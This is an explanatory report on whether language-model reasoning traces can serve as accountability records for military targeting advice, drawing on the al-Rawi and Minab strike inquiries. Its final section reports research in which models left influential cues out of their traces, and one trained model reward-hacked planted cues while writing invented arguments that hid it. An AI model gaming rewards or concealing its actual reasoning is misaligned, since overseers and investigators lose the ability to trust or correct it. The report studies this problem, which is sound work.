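# Language Model Reasoning Traces as Accountability Records for Military Advice

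## What a reasoning trace is and what an inquiry would want from it

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes before it gives its final answer. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers now train most leading models to work through a problem in writing before answering. The result often reads like a person's working notes, with the facts set out, a first idea tried and dropped, and a conclusion at the end.

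Armed forces have begun to use language models to help staffs assess intelligence and plan operations. If a decision that drew on a model's advice goes wrong, an administrative, disciplinary, criminal or parliamentary inquiry may follow. Its members may find a stored trace that appears to give the reasons for the advice. How much they can learn from the trace depends on how the model came to write it.

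### What the software does for a staff

A decision-support system gathers information and proposes options while a person decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates such systems to the 1970s, when they ran on elaborate decision trees. A modern system merges sensor feeds, intercepted messages and written reports into one picture of the situation, then generates and ranks courses of action. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) lists tasks that officials and vendors have proposed, including mapping enemy forces, planning resupply, selecting artillery targets and forecasting whether a plan will succeed. With a language model, the system can also draft briefings and answer an officer's questions in ordinary English. The Pentagon's AI chief said that the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product, has replaced "six, eight, ten" older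 data-analysis systems (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026). Anthropic's model Claude went onto a cloud service for classified use in November 2024, according to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025).

In an invented case, a staff asks such a system whether a warehouse is in military use. The model's input also contains an old database entry that labels the building "ammunition store", a recent report of food distribution there, and a remark by the commander that he expects the warehouse to be a target. The model writes a trace and then answers "military use likely". The trace cites the database label but does not mention the commander's remark.

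The remark shows only what a superior officer expects and is not evidence about the building, so an investigator would want to know whether it affected the model's answer.

### How the model writes the trace and the answer

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the network processes all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

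Older models began answering immediately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shows the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until ground, and sits dry until drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then explained how that fitted each line. A reasoning model first wrote out what each line suggested, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean.

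Writing out intermediate results can help a model solve harder problems. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that one run of the network performs a fixed depth of computation, however hard the problem is. Once the model has written an intermediate result into the text, the next run can start from it. A trace can therefore serve as working memory, and a harder problem can get a longer trace. This does not establish that the model used any particular trace in this way.

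A reasoning model samples the trace token by token until it produces a marker that ends the thinking. It then samples the answer in the same way, and each token of the answer depends on both the user's prompt and the trace (Valluri, Nguyen and Grover, *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models*, 2026). *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) likewise describes the output as an opening marker, the trace, a closing marker and then the answer. The network processes all of this as one continuous text. The markers let other software separate the trace from the answer, and the people who build a system choose whether to show, store or delete the trace.

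The mathematics is short. Write *q* for the prompt, *r* for the trace and *a* for the answer. Then, as in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025),

p(r, a | q) = p(r | q) × p(a | q, r)

The probability that the model produces a particular trace and answer is the probability of the trace given the prompt, multiplied by the probability of the answer given the prompt and the trace. Each of these two probabilities is a product of token probabilities, one for each token.

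The prompt appears in both factors. When the model writes "likely", the commander's remark is still in the text the network is processing and can affect that word without passing through the trace. The remark can also act earlier, by making a trace that focuses on the ammunition label more probable than one that focuses on the food. It may also have no effect, and the stored text could be identical in all these cases.

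Some made-up numbers show how the earlier route works. A given prompt can lead to many different traces, so the overall chance of an answer is a sum over all of them:

P(a | q) = Σ p(r | q) × p(a | q, r), summed over every possible trace r

Suppose that, with the remark in the prompt, 70% of the model's traces are about the label and 30% are about the food, and that the model answers "likely" after 90% of the label traces and 20% of the food traces. The chance of "likely" is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%. Without the remark, suppose only 40% of the traces are about the label, and the answer rates for each kind of trace stay the same. The chance falls to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 48%. The remark raises the chance of "likely" by 21 percentage points, even though no trace mentions it and each trace leads to its answer in the way it appears to.

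The expression leaves out the internal computation at each token. Every probability in it results from a run of the network, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that a model performs billions of computations for each word. A stored trace preserves the output tokens but none of the intermediate values. Researchers can recover some of those values with special tools, but Anthropic's method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and a person needed several hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words.

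### Explanations that come afterwards

In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The researchers found two parallel paths inside the network, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and one that determined its last digit. When they asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of calculating.

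The account with the carried 1 is an after-the-fact explanation, which a model gives when asked why it answered as it did. The model generates it from a prompt that now includes the earlier answer and the question "why?". The explanation did not exist when the model produced the answer, so it cannot have contributed to it. A trace can contribute because it comes before the answer. Reasons within the final answer are harder to classify, since a model may state its verdict first and its reasons second, as with the sugar cube.

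The literature often doesn't distinguish reasoning traces from explanations given later. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, use "self-explanation" for both and doubt both, partly because the model generates an explanation by the same process as any other text, without access to information about how it made its prediction. An inquiry should still keep track of which text came before the advice and which came after. If an officer asks the system the next morning why it thought the warehouse was military, and files the reply as "the model's reasoning", the file contains an explanation written after the advice was given. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, cite psychological research showing that humans, too, are notoriously inaccurate when they explain their own decisions in retrospect.

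### Faithful, correct, plausible

A trace is faithful if it correctly reports the factors and steps that produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes gives the model's actual reasons. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because legal consequences would depend on a false account that nobody has reason to question.

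Whether a trace is faithful does not depend on whether the answer is correct. If soldiers later enter the warehouse and find only flour, the answer "military use likely" was wrong, but the trace was still faithful if the old label produced that answer. If they find shells, the answer was right, but the trace was unfaithful if the model would have answered differently without the commander's remark. An officer who reads that the database lists an ammunition store will probably find the trace plausible either way.

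Nwadike and colleagues add a further property, validity, meaning whether the steps are sound. A trace that moves directly from an old label to a conclusion about present use might reflect the model's grounds exactly and still be a poor argument. Finding such a weakness has some value to an inquiry, since a careful reader on the staff could have caught it.

Researchers disagree about whether a trace is unfaithful if it omits a cue that influenced the answer. Nwadike and colleagues relay the argument that many tests expect a trace to name every cue that mattered, and so confuse whether the trace is complete with whether it helped produce the answer. A cue can affect the answer through the trace without being mentioned in it, as the remark did in the arithmetic above. This is a reasonable defence of the trace as a working part of the model, but it doesn't help an investigator, for whom the missing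 remark may be the most important fact. A definition that asks for the factors behind the answer has to count the omission against the trace.

A trace that falls short of strict faithfulness may still be partly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that nobody will find a strictly faithful explanation, because anything a person can read approximates the computation and loses information. They call for judging faithfulness by degree, which may differ between models, tasks, and even individual inputs. The warehouse trace, for example, could be accurate about the label and misleading about the remark.

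Even a careful reader cannot tell from a trace alone whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness, they would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, but these rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes.

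*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers evidence that a model's explanations and reasoning traces do carry information about what it will do. In its experiments, predictor models tried to forecast another model's behaviour with and without that model's explanations. The explanations helped for every model studied, and for the best performers they corrected roughly a third of the wrong forecasts. Using reasoning traces instead led to the same conclusion. But most of the wrong forecasts stayed wrong, and an average over many questions is weak support for a finding about a single case, such as the advice on one warehouse.

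### Three questions for a stored trace

If an attack on the warehouse led to an inquiry, its members would want to know what text the model produced, what the staff saw and relied on, and why the model gave that advice.

An inquiry can use a stored trace to establish what text the model produced, provided that the system kept the raw trace and not a summary. The trace needs to be stored when it is produced because models usually sample tokens at random, so a later run on the same prompt may give a different trace and even a different answer. If the prompt is stored too, the inquiry can establish that the model was given the remark and that the trace did not mention it.

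The trace alone cannot show an inquiry what the staff saw. Officers may never have opened it, and the screen may have shown only the words "military use likely". The interaction log, which is the stored record of inputs, retrieved documents, tool calls, outputs, times and users, can show who received which text and when. Probasco and colleagues advise militaries to log and retain data on the use of these systems routinely. Establishing whether an officer relied on the text is harder. It requires the decision record, which is a person's written or signed account of the decision and its grounds, and probably interviews as well. What the staff saw and relied on is important because the law judges a commander on the information available at the time. The trace's faithfulness has little bearing on this question, since an unfaithful trace that an officer read and believed still informed the decision.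 An officer may also have used the trace sensibly without believing it, as Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend, by weighing it as an argument rather than treating it as an account of how the model reached its conclusion.

Both of these questions concern what the documents contained, who had them, and what people did with them. The question of why the model gave its advice concerns causes. Doshi-Velez and colleagues, a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, studied when American law demands explanations from human decision-makers and what those explanations must contain. One ground for demanding an explanation is a suspicion that the decision-maker used irrelevant or inadequate information. In the warehouse file, the commander's remark is an example of irrelevant information, and the old label is an example of inadequate information. They concluded that an explanation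 should let an observer determine how far a particular input influenced the outcome. It should identify the main factors, establish whether changing one of them would have changed the decision, or explain why two similar cases came out differently.

For the warehouse, that means asking whether the model would still have written "likely" without the remark, or without the label. It might also mean asking why the model rated another building with an equally old label "unclear". The record of the actual run cannot show what would have happened without the remark, because the model never received that input. The trace does suggest the hypothesis that the label produced the answer. It does not mention the remark, but that is equally consistent with the remark having had no effect and with the model answering "unclear" without it.

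## What military systems store, and what two strike inquiries could establish

Official inquiries into two American strikes have raised the question of what part AI played. No public evidence suggests that either inquiry examined a language model's reasoning trace. In the Iraqi case, the military could not tell whether its AI had helped choose the target. In the Iranian case, the most important evidence so far is an old database entry and a correction that an analyst stored in an unconnected tool.

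### The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2–3 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on an American base in Jordan. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. That month Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that computer vision software had helped identify the targets. The software, which finds and labels objects in images, came from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017.

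The Defense Department later accepted that the strikes had killed one civilian. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, identified him as al-Rawi. When the reporters asked CENTCOM whether AI had caused the error, a spokesperson said a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson also said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

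Airwars presents the answers as an apparent contradiction. Both could be true if nobody recorded which strikes had used the software, because an investigator would then find no indication of AI in a strike's file. In that case, "no indication" is very weak evidence that AI was not used, but anyone who heard only that answer would have taken it for a denial.

The military may also not have looked for a record of Maven's part in the al-Rawi strike. Airwars has reviewed many American civilian-harm assessments, including more than 1,000 that the New York Times obtained in 2022, and found none that investigated the technology used in choosing the target. The assessments are mainly meant to establish whether a strike harmed civilians. A record of Maven's part could exist without having reached the people who assessed al-Rawi's death.

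A reasoning trace could not have helped here, because a computer-vision model of this kind draws boxes around objects without writing any reasoning, and Claude became available on the classified cloud only nine months after the strike. CENTCOM lacked a much simpler record linking the strike to whatever the software had detected. If every detection had carried an identifier, and the file on the parked car had listed the identifiers that analysts relied on, a clerk could have answered the reporters' question in minutes.

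Such links break easily when people copy information from one system to another. In 2025 the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which supplies the military with satellite imagery and analysis, said that his agency now used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. The disclosure should help future inquiries if it stays with the information when an officer pastes coordinates into a target file.

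### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. Iranian officials put the number above 175.

The Pentagon has not published its findings. Most of what the public knows comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously, and some of it comes from one outlet repeating another's reporting. The accounts agree fairly well about the data but much less about the software.

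The school building once belonged to a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard navy. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), a New York Times report republished by the Oman Observer, used satellite images to show that a fence was built between them between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building had gone, and the site had gained public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency still gave CENTCOM data that coded the building as a military target, and CENTCOM officers used this outdated data to create the strike coordinates. When the report appeared in March, investigators did not yet know whether the agency had held newer information.

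Later reporting suggests that an analyst noticed the change in 2019. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which credits the Los Angeles Times, the analyst flagged it in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. At least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the official one.

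CENTCOM's staff may have had another reason to doubt the entry. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources described alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform that prompted staff to re-verify old intelligence. The sources said officials ignored the alerts for "expediency".

The difference between the note and the alerts matters for accountability. A planner could not have acted on a note that never reached the target database, so the fault lies with whoever left the systems unconnected for years. But ignoring an alert is an act by a particular person at a particular time, which the platform can record.

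The fullest account of the unreleased review comes from a Bloomberg investigation of September 2026. Erfan (2026) summarises that investigation in an openly partisan newsletter article, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, so the details below are second-hand. The headline goes further than the article, which lists overreliance on AI as one of several causes, alongside old intelligence and staff cuts.

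According to this account, the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The overall figure is plausible. The law professor Crootof (2026) writes in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that the department had earlier hired about 166 people for this work. A 90% cut would leave about 17.

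The remaining staff had to work fast. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. Some CENTCOM personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not.

Palantir, Maven's developer, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. Erfan takes the update as an admission in practice. That inference seems hasty, since a company can add a safety check after an accident without having promised one before. The contract, the training material and the screens that CENTCOM staff used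 would show whether the staff had good reason to expect such a check.

### Did the software choose the site?

Reports disagree about how the school came to be on the list for the first day. In March, officials told the New York Times that the error was probably human and unlikely to have come from new technology. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, went further, citing interviews with former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. He reported that the compound had probably been on a CENTCOM target list that people had compiled over decades, and that human reviewers should have rechecked it in the last day or two before the strike. He also thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

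Citing a preliminary CENTCOM assessment, Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the school was put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but he also calls AI's role in the strike unclear. In October, EconoTimes cited Bloomberg in reporting that Maven had recommended the site (*Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026).

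These accounts may both be true. Analysts could have put the compound on a list many years ago, and Maven could then have drawn on that list and ranked the compound highly on the day of the strike. In that case, the analysts would have made the original mistake, and Maven would have passed it on so quickly that people had little time to catch it. Confirming this would require a record of when the compound was added to each list and who or what added it. The Pentagon may have such a record but has not released it.

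Publication has been long delayed. CENTCOM received the findings of an independent investigation in April, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, and an official explained the further wait by saying that the failures went back years. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) quotes the head of CENTCOM as saying in May that the inquiry was "coming to an end". In July, more than two dozen senators asked for an unclassified account within a week. The Pentagon told Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, that the investigation was ongoing, but officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported on 15 October that the Pentagon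 planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections. No release has come to light as of early December.

### What is public about Claude's part

The Maven Smart System uses several kinds of AI, and only some of them write text. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington research institute, describes computer-vision models that label objects in drone and satellite feeds. A separate recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike a target. The language-model features run through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP) and used Claude until the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026.

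CSIS, citing unpublished Palantir documents, names three of these features. Maven Threads lets users analyse documents they upload. Maven Agent Studio offers assistants with access to an organisation's own information and tools. Maven Logic gives staff a no-code way to build and test functions that call a language model. A former Maven technology chief told the writer of a book on the programme that language models can also search thousands of computer-vision detections for patterns over time.

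A report that "Maven recommended the site" does not establish that a language model wrote anything about it. The recommendation could have come from a ranking algorithm that leaves a score but no reasoning text. Accounts of Claude's role also differ. Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. The New York Times reported that it does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Klare describes a much larger role, writing that commanders can use the combined system to generate target lists by category and rank them by strategic importance.

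If Claude summarised a file on the Minab compound, an investigator would mainly want to know whether the summary kept the date of the old entry. If Claude ranked the compound against other sites, there might be a trace in which it compared them, and the investigator would want to know what information Claude had received about each one.

The New York Times reported that investigators had examined whether AI models, data-processing programs or other technical means were to blame. The public does not know whether anyone used Claude on the Minab site or, if so, what text Claude received or produced and whether investigators read any of it. "Examined" could mean anything from reading stored prompts and traces to asking a few officers what they remembered. Investigators could also have reasoned that the label was wrong before any model processed it, and stopped there.

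Crootof would probably regard much of this as a distraction. She notes that speculation about Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for defence customers, spread because the strike came days after the company's public quarrel with the Pentagon. She blames a badly designed process for selecting targets, whether or not it used AI, and thinks blaming the technology would let the Pentagon avoid fixing that process. The evidence about Minab supports her so far, since the stale entry, the unconnected tool and the missing staff would all have been dangerous even without a language model. Still, investigators need a record even to rule the model out, and the al-Rawi case shows how weak a denial is without one.

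Even a perfectly stored trace might have added little at Minab. Suppose an officer had asked Claude about the building, and Claude could search only the official target database. In its trace, Claude might have cited the military label, noted the naval base next door and reached a sensible-looking conclusion. It could not have cited the analyst's 2019 correction, which was stored in a tool it could not search. Someone who read only the trace would find nothing wrong. To discover the problem, an investigator would need a list of the sources the system had searched, and would then have to ask what information they lacked. The trace would also not show what the internet search Albergotti has in mind could have found, if the model was on a classified network and unable to run one, as may be the case.

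### The platform's log

When a language model advises a military staff, its text can appear in several places. The platform that connects the model to the data may keep an interaction log, and the officer's screen shows some version of the output. The model also generates a raw reasoning trace, but the supplier's terms and software determine whether the platform receives it.

Palantir's public documentation gives some idea of what a platform can record. Palantir's *AI ethics and governance* describes AIP's features under headings that correspond to principles of responsible AI. It is written for customers in general, does not specifically cover military installations, and gives no retention periods.

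Under the heading "Traceable", Palantir lists audit logs that capture "all system interactions", along with model evaluations and deployment decisions. Data Lineage, listed under the same heading, records where data came from and how software transformed it. In the Minab case, an investigator could have used such a record to trace the strike coordinates back to the Defense Intelligence Agency's entry and its date.

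Palantir lists the view of the model's reasoning separately, under "Explainable". It is a debug view in AIP Logic, the tool for building functions around a language model, and it gives "visibility into chain-of-thought reasoning" and into how the model calls other tools. Developers use a debug view to find out why a function is not working properly. Palantir says that this one works in real time, but does not say that the audit log keeps the reasoning it displays. "All system interactions" might include the full text of every trace, or it might mean only an entry recording that a certain user ran a certain function at 14:05.

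Palantir also offers "execution traces", which in software usually means records of which functions ran, in what order and for how long. These are useful evidence, but they are not reasoning traces. An inquiry that asks a contractor for "the traces" could receive thousands of lines of execution data without any of the model's reasoning.

Some of the other features come closer to recording what an inquiry needs from people. Palantir lists, under "Accountable", audit trails of who made which decisions and when, and Checkpoints, a feature that can require someone to acknowledge and justify a decision that AI suggested. If an officer had to type a sentence before accepting "military use likely" for the warehouse, that sentence would be part of the decision record and better evidence of the officer's reasons than anything the model wrote. However, an officer with forty targets to clear may type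 the same sentence for each one.

Maven plausibly has most of these features, since Palantir's unpublished documentation, as quoted by CSIS, describes Maven as running on the company's general platform, and Maven Logic sounds very much like AIP Logic. But the public descriptions do not establish that Maven Logic includes the debug view, or that CENTCOM has set it to keep what appears there. The al-Rawi case is a reason not to assume that such records are kept, because Maven's software had helped pick targets that night and CENTCOM still could not connect it to a particular strike two years later.

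For the invented warehouse, a good log would contain the officer's question, the database entry and its date, the report of food distribution, the commander's remark, the model version, and the answer and its time. It would also record which sources the system had searched without finding anything. An investigator could use this log to show that the remark was in the model's input even if nobody had kept the trace. But a trace without the input would contain no sign that the commander had said anything.

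### The officer's screen

A log of the data does not show what the user saw on the screen. CSIS describes Maven's interface as a live map that many users share. A yellow box marks a potential target in a video feed. The user can select the target, compare ways of striking it by time, distance and fuel, give the order and watch the result, all without leaving the program. In 2024 CENTCOM's installation drew on 179 data sources, and the number has since grown.

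A display like this changes from minute to minute. Investigators trying to rebuild what an officer saw at 06:10 would need the state of every relevant feed at that moment, the software version, the officer's access rights and the map layers the officer had switched on. Thorough logs may make that possible, but rebuilding the view would be slower and less reliable than looking at a stored copy of the screen.

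An older accident shows why the difference matters. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship in the Strait of Hormuz, shot down an Iranian passenger plane and killed 290 people. Crootof treats this as a case of people deferring to a machine, and writes that the ship's combat system had marked the plane with a fighter jet icon, although other data contradicted it. To judge the crew fairly, an investigator would need both the icon, which helps explain the mistake, and the other data, which suggests how the crew might have avoided it. The investigator would also need to know how easily the crew could check the icon against that data.

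A language model's output raises the same problem because it can appear on screen at several lengths. The warehouse answer might have come with a short explanation, or a button that opened a longer one. To show that the longer text appeared on the officer's screen, the log must record when someone pressed the button, and even that does not show that the officer read to the end.

If the platform stored the reported alerts at Minab, investigators can find out whether one appeared for the school, who was logged in and how long passed before that person moved on. They would have to ask the person why, because the log entry could be the same whether an officer closed the alert after checking fresh imagery or without reading it.

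### Raw, summarised and hidden traces

The platform can store only the reasoning text it receives, and suppliers have differed widely in how much they provide. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) traces the early history, starting with OpenAI's o1 model in September 2024. It reports that people who used o1 saw a summary of its reasoning. Developers who built their own products on the model did not get the summary, though they paid for every token of the hidden text.

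OpenAI had two main reasons for hiding the raw trace. First, it wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of trouble. If customers could see the text, the company would be under pressure to train the model to keep it presentable, and the model might learn to leave problematic reasoning out of the trace. The second reason was commercial, since a competitor can use a strong model's reasoning to train a cheaper one, a practice known as distillation.

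The Chinese company DeepSeek then released its R1 model, which showed its full reasoning. This proved popular and put pressure on Western companies. By June 2025, according to the same article, Anthropic also showed the full reasoning, while OpenAI gave only a summary, and only to verified customers. That information is now a year and a half old, and suppliers can change their terms with any new model. An inquiry would have to find out what the supplier returned on the day of the advice, for that model version and under that contract.

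Besides showing, summarising or withholding the raw text, a supplier can return the reasoning in encrypted form, which the customer can store but not read. The log then looks complete, but investigators would need the supplier's cooperation to decrypt the reasoning. A military could instead use its own computers to run an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters the developer has published, and keep the entire raw trace.

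If Claude Gov, the government version of Claude, runs in a classified cloud that Anthropic's staff cannot access, the company may have no copy of the reasoning text, and any text the platform does not store would be lost. If Anthropic does keep copies, an inquiry might have to request them from the company, which the Pentagon has since labelled a supply-chain risk. It is unclear from CSIS's account of Maven which arrangement applied, or whether Claude passed the platform its raw reasoning, a summary or only its answers.

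The arrangement is also likely to change. CSIS reports that OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have agreed to provide their technology on classified networks, although it was unclear which of their models would reach Maven. Palantir says its software can work with many models. An officer might therefore ask the same question in the same software a few months apart and leave two quite different records, because the model had changed and the new supplier returned less of its model's reasoning.

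A summary can look perfectly reasonable and still drop the step that matters. Suppose that the raw trace for the warehouse was this:

> The database lists the building as an ammunition store. The entry is years old, and I found no later check. There is a recent report of food distribution, so the use may have changed. No imagery is available. I will treat the label as current. Military use is likely.

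Another model then shortens it for the officer's screen:

> The database lists the building as an ammunition store. A recent report of food distribution does not rule out military use. Military use is likely.

The summary contains nothing false, but it omits the age of the entry, the lack of imagery and the decision to treat the label as current, an assumption the whole argument depends on. The summarising model also added an argument that the advising model never wrote. In the raw trace, the food report is treated as a sign that the building's use may have changed, whereas the summary presents it as compatible with continued military use.

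An inquiry that had only the summary would probably conclude that the model had overlooked the age of the entry. With the raw trace, it would learn that a doubt about the entry's age appeared in the trace but not in the summary shown to the officer. Since the officer could not have acted on a warning that was not on the screen, attention would shift to the people who decided to show summaries to a targeting staff. The summary is still the better evidence of what the officer knew, because it is the text the officer had.

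Neither the raw trace nor the summary mentions the commander's remark. Its absence from the raw trace establishes at least that the model did not write about it, but its absence from the summary does not, because the summarising model might have cut a line such as "commander expects this to be a target" as irrelevant to the building. Investigators who had both texts could compare them to check. Customers cannot do this when the supplier withholds the raw trace, and *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* reported in 2025 that no tools existed for assessing how closely such summaries matched the full reasoning.

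## How often traces leave out what changed the answer

The raw trace in the warehouse case does not mention the commander's remark. This omission is good evidence that the remark made no difference if models nearly always mention what changed their answers, but very weak evidence if they often leave it out. Researchers measure how often models leave it out by planting a cue in a question, so that they know what changed the answer before anyone reads the trace.

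### Planting a cue

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced the method. In one version, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 a few worked multiple-choice examples before the real question, with the options reordered so that the right answer in every example was "(A)". The pattern influenced the models' answers, but their written reasoning systematically omitted it. When the researchers biased the models towards wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of 13 tasks, and the models often wrote reasons for the wrong option. In a test of social bias, the models gave answers that fitted stereotypes and justified them on other grounds.

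Most later experiments follow a simpler recipe. A researcher asks a model a question with options A to D, and the model answers B. The researcher asks again, adding a cue towards a different option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model still answers B, or moves to D, the case drops out. If it moves to C, the cue probably caused the change, and the researcher checks whether the second trace mentions the professor. Another language model usually does the checking, because a large experiment produces thousands of traces. The result is a mention rate:

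F = (moves to the cued option where the trace mentions the cue) ÷ (all moves to the cued option)

A mention rate of 25% means that when the answer moved to the cued option, three out of four traces left out the cue. It doesn't measure how often the model follows cues.

Some of those answers would have moved to C anyway, since models sample their words at random. A trace that omits the professor in such a case has left out nothing that mattered, so the raw rate is too low. Chen and colleagues (2025), whose experiment at Anthropic is the best known of this kind, correct for this by looking at moves to options that nobody cued. Take the questions where the first answer differed from the cued option. Write *p* for the share of them where the answer moves to the cued option, *q* for the share where it moves to some other option, and *n* for the number of options. If chance moves spread evenly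 over the options, then q ÷ (n − 2) is the share that would have reached the cued option by chance. The fraction of moves that the cue really caused is

α = 1 − q ÷ ((n − 2) × p)

and the corrected mention rate is F ÷ α, with a ceiling of 100%.

As an invented example, suppose there are 100 questions with four options each. After the cue, 30 answers move to the cued option and 10 move to one of the other two. Chance would account for about 5 of the 30, so α is 25/30. If 9 of the 30 traces mention the cue, the raw rate is 30% and the corrected rate is 36%.

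The assumption of an even spread is doubtful when the cue points to the right answer. A model that tries a question again is more likely to switch to the right option than to any particular wrong one, so the correction counts some of the model's own successes as effects of the cue. The more recent *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to write more faithful traces, avoids most of this problem. It uses only cues towards wrong answers and only questions that the model first answered correctly. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to give the cued answer by chance.

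Models may mention wrong cues more readily than right ones. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this holds more widely, tests that use misleading cues will make traces look more complete than they are. An inquiry would also be less likely to find the commander's hunch about the warehouse in the trace if the hunch was right.

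### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of cue. In some prompts, a professor or user favoured an option, the conversation showed the model already choosing it, or a visual mark stood beside it. In others, the answer appeared in metadata attached to the question, in code that seemed to grade the test, or in a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system.

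According to Anthropic's summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue 25% of the time on average across all six cues, and R1 did so 39% of the time. For the class of cues that included the unauthorised-access message, Claude's rate was higher than its average, at 41%, while R1's was lower, at 19%. A reader who had learned what to expect from one model's traces would therefore have misjudged the other's.

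Traces that left out the cue were, on average, substantially longer than those that mentioned it. This is a reason for investigators not to treat three pages of careful reasoning as a sign that nothing is missing. Mention rates were also lower on harder questions. Chen and colleagues compared MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, with GPQA, a harder set of graduate-level science questions. The rate on GPQA was 44% lower for Claude and 32% lower for R1, in relative terms.

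The researchers thought outcome-based training, which rewards a model for correct final answers whatever its trace contains, might help. They reasoned that a model that learned to rely more on its trace would also put more of what mattered into it. When they trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and coding problems, mention rates at first rose by a relative 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA. The rates then levelled off at 28% and 20% respectively, despite much more training.

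In a further experiment, the researchers again planted cues towards wrong answers, but this time the training rewarded the model for choosing those answers. Exploiting such cues is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the task's designers did not intend. The model learned to exploit the cues in more than 99% of cases. In most of the test scenarios, its traces mentioned using the cues less than 2% of the time, and they often contained an invented argument for the wrong answer. In one of Anthropic's illustrations, a model is given a medical question about what increases cancer risk, along with a cue towards "fish", and writes a long argument for fish.

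A military buyer should probably worry more about this result than about the 25%, because a supplier might train a model on feedback from users. If officers tended to rate advice higher when it agreed with them, the training would reward the model for agreeing but not for mentioning the agreement in its trace. This extrapolates from quiz questions, and the reward in Anthropic's experiment was far more obvious than an officer's preferences would be.

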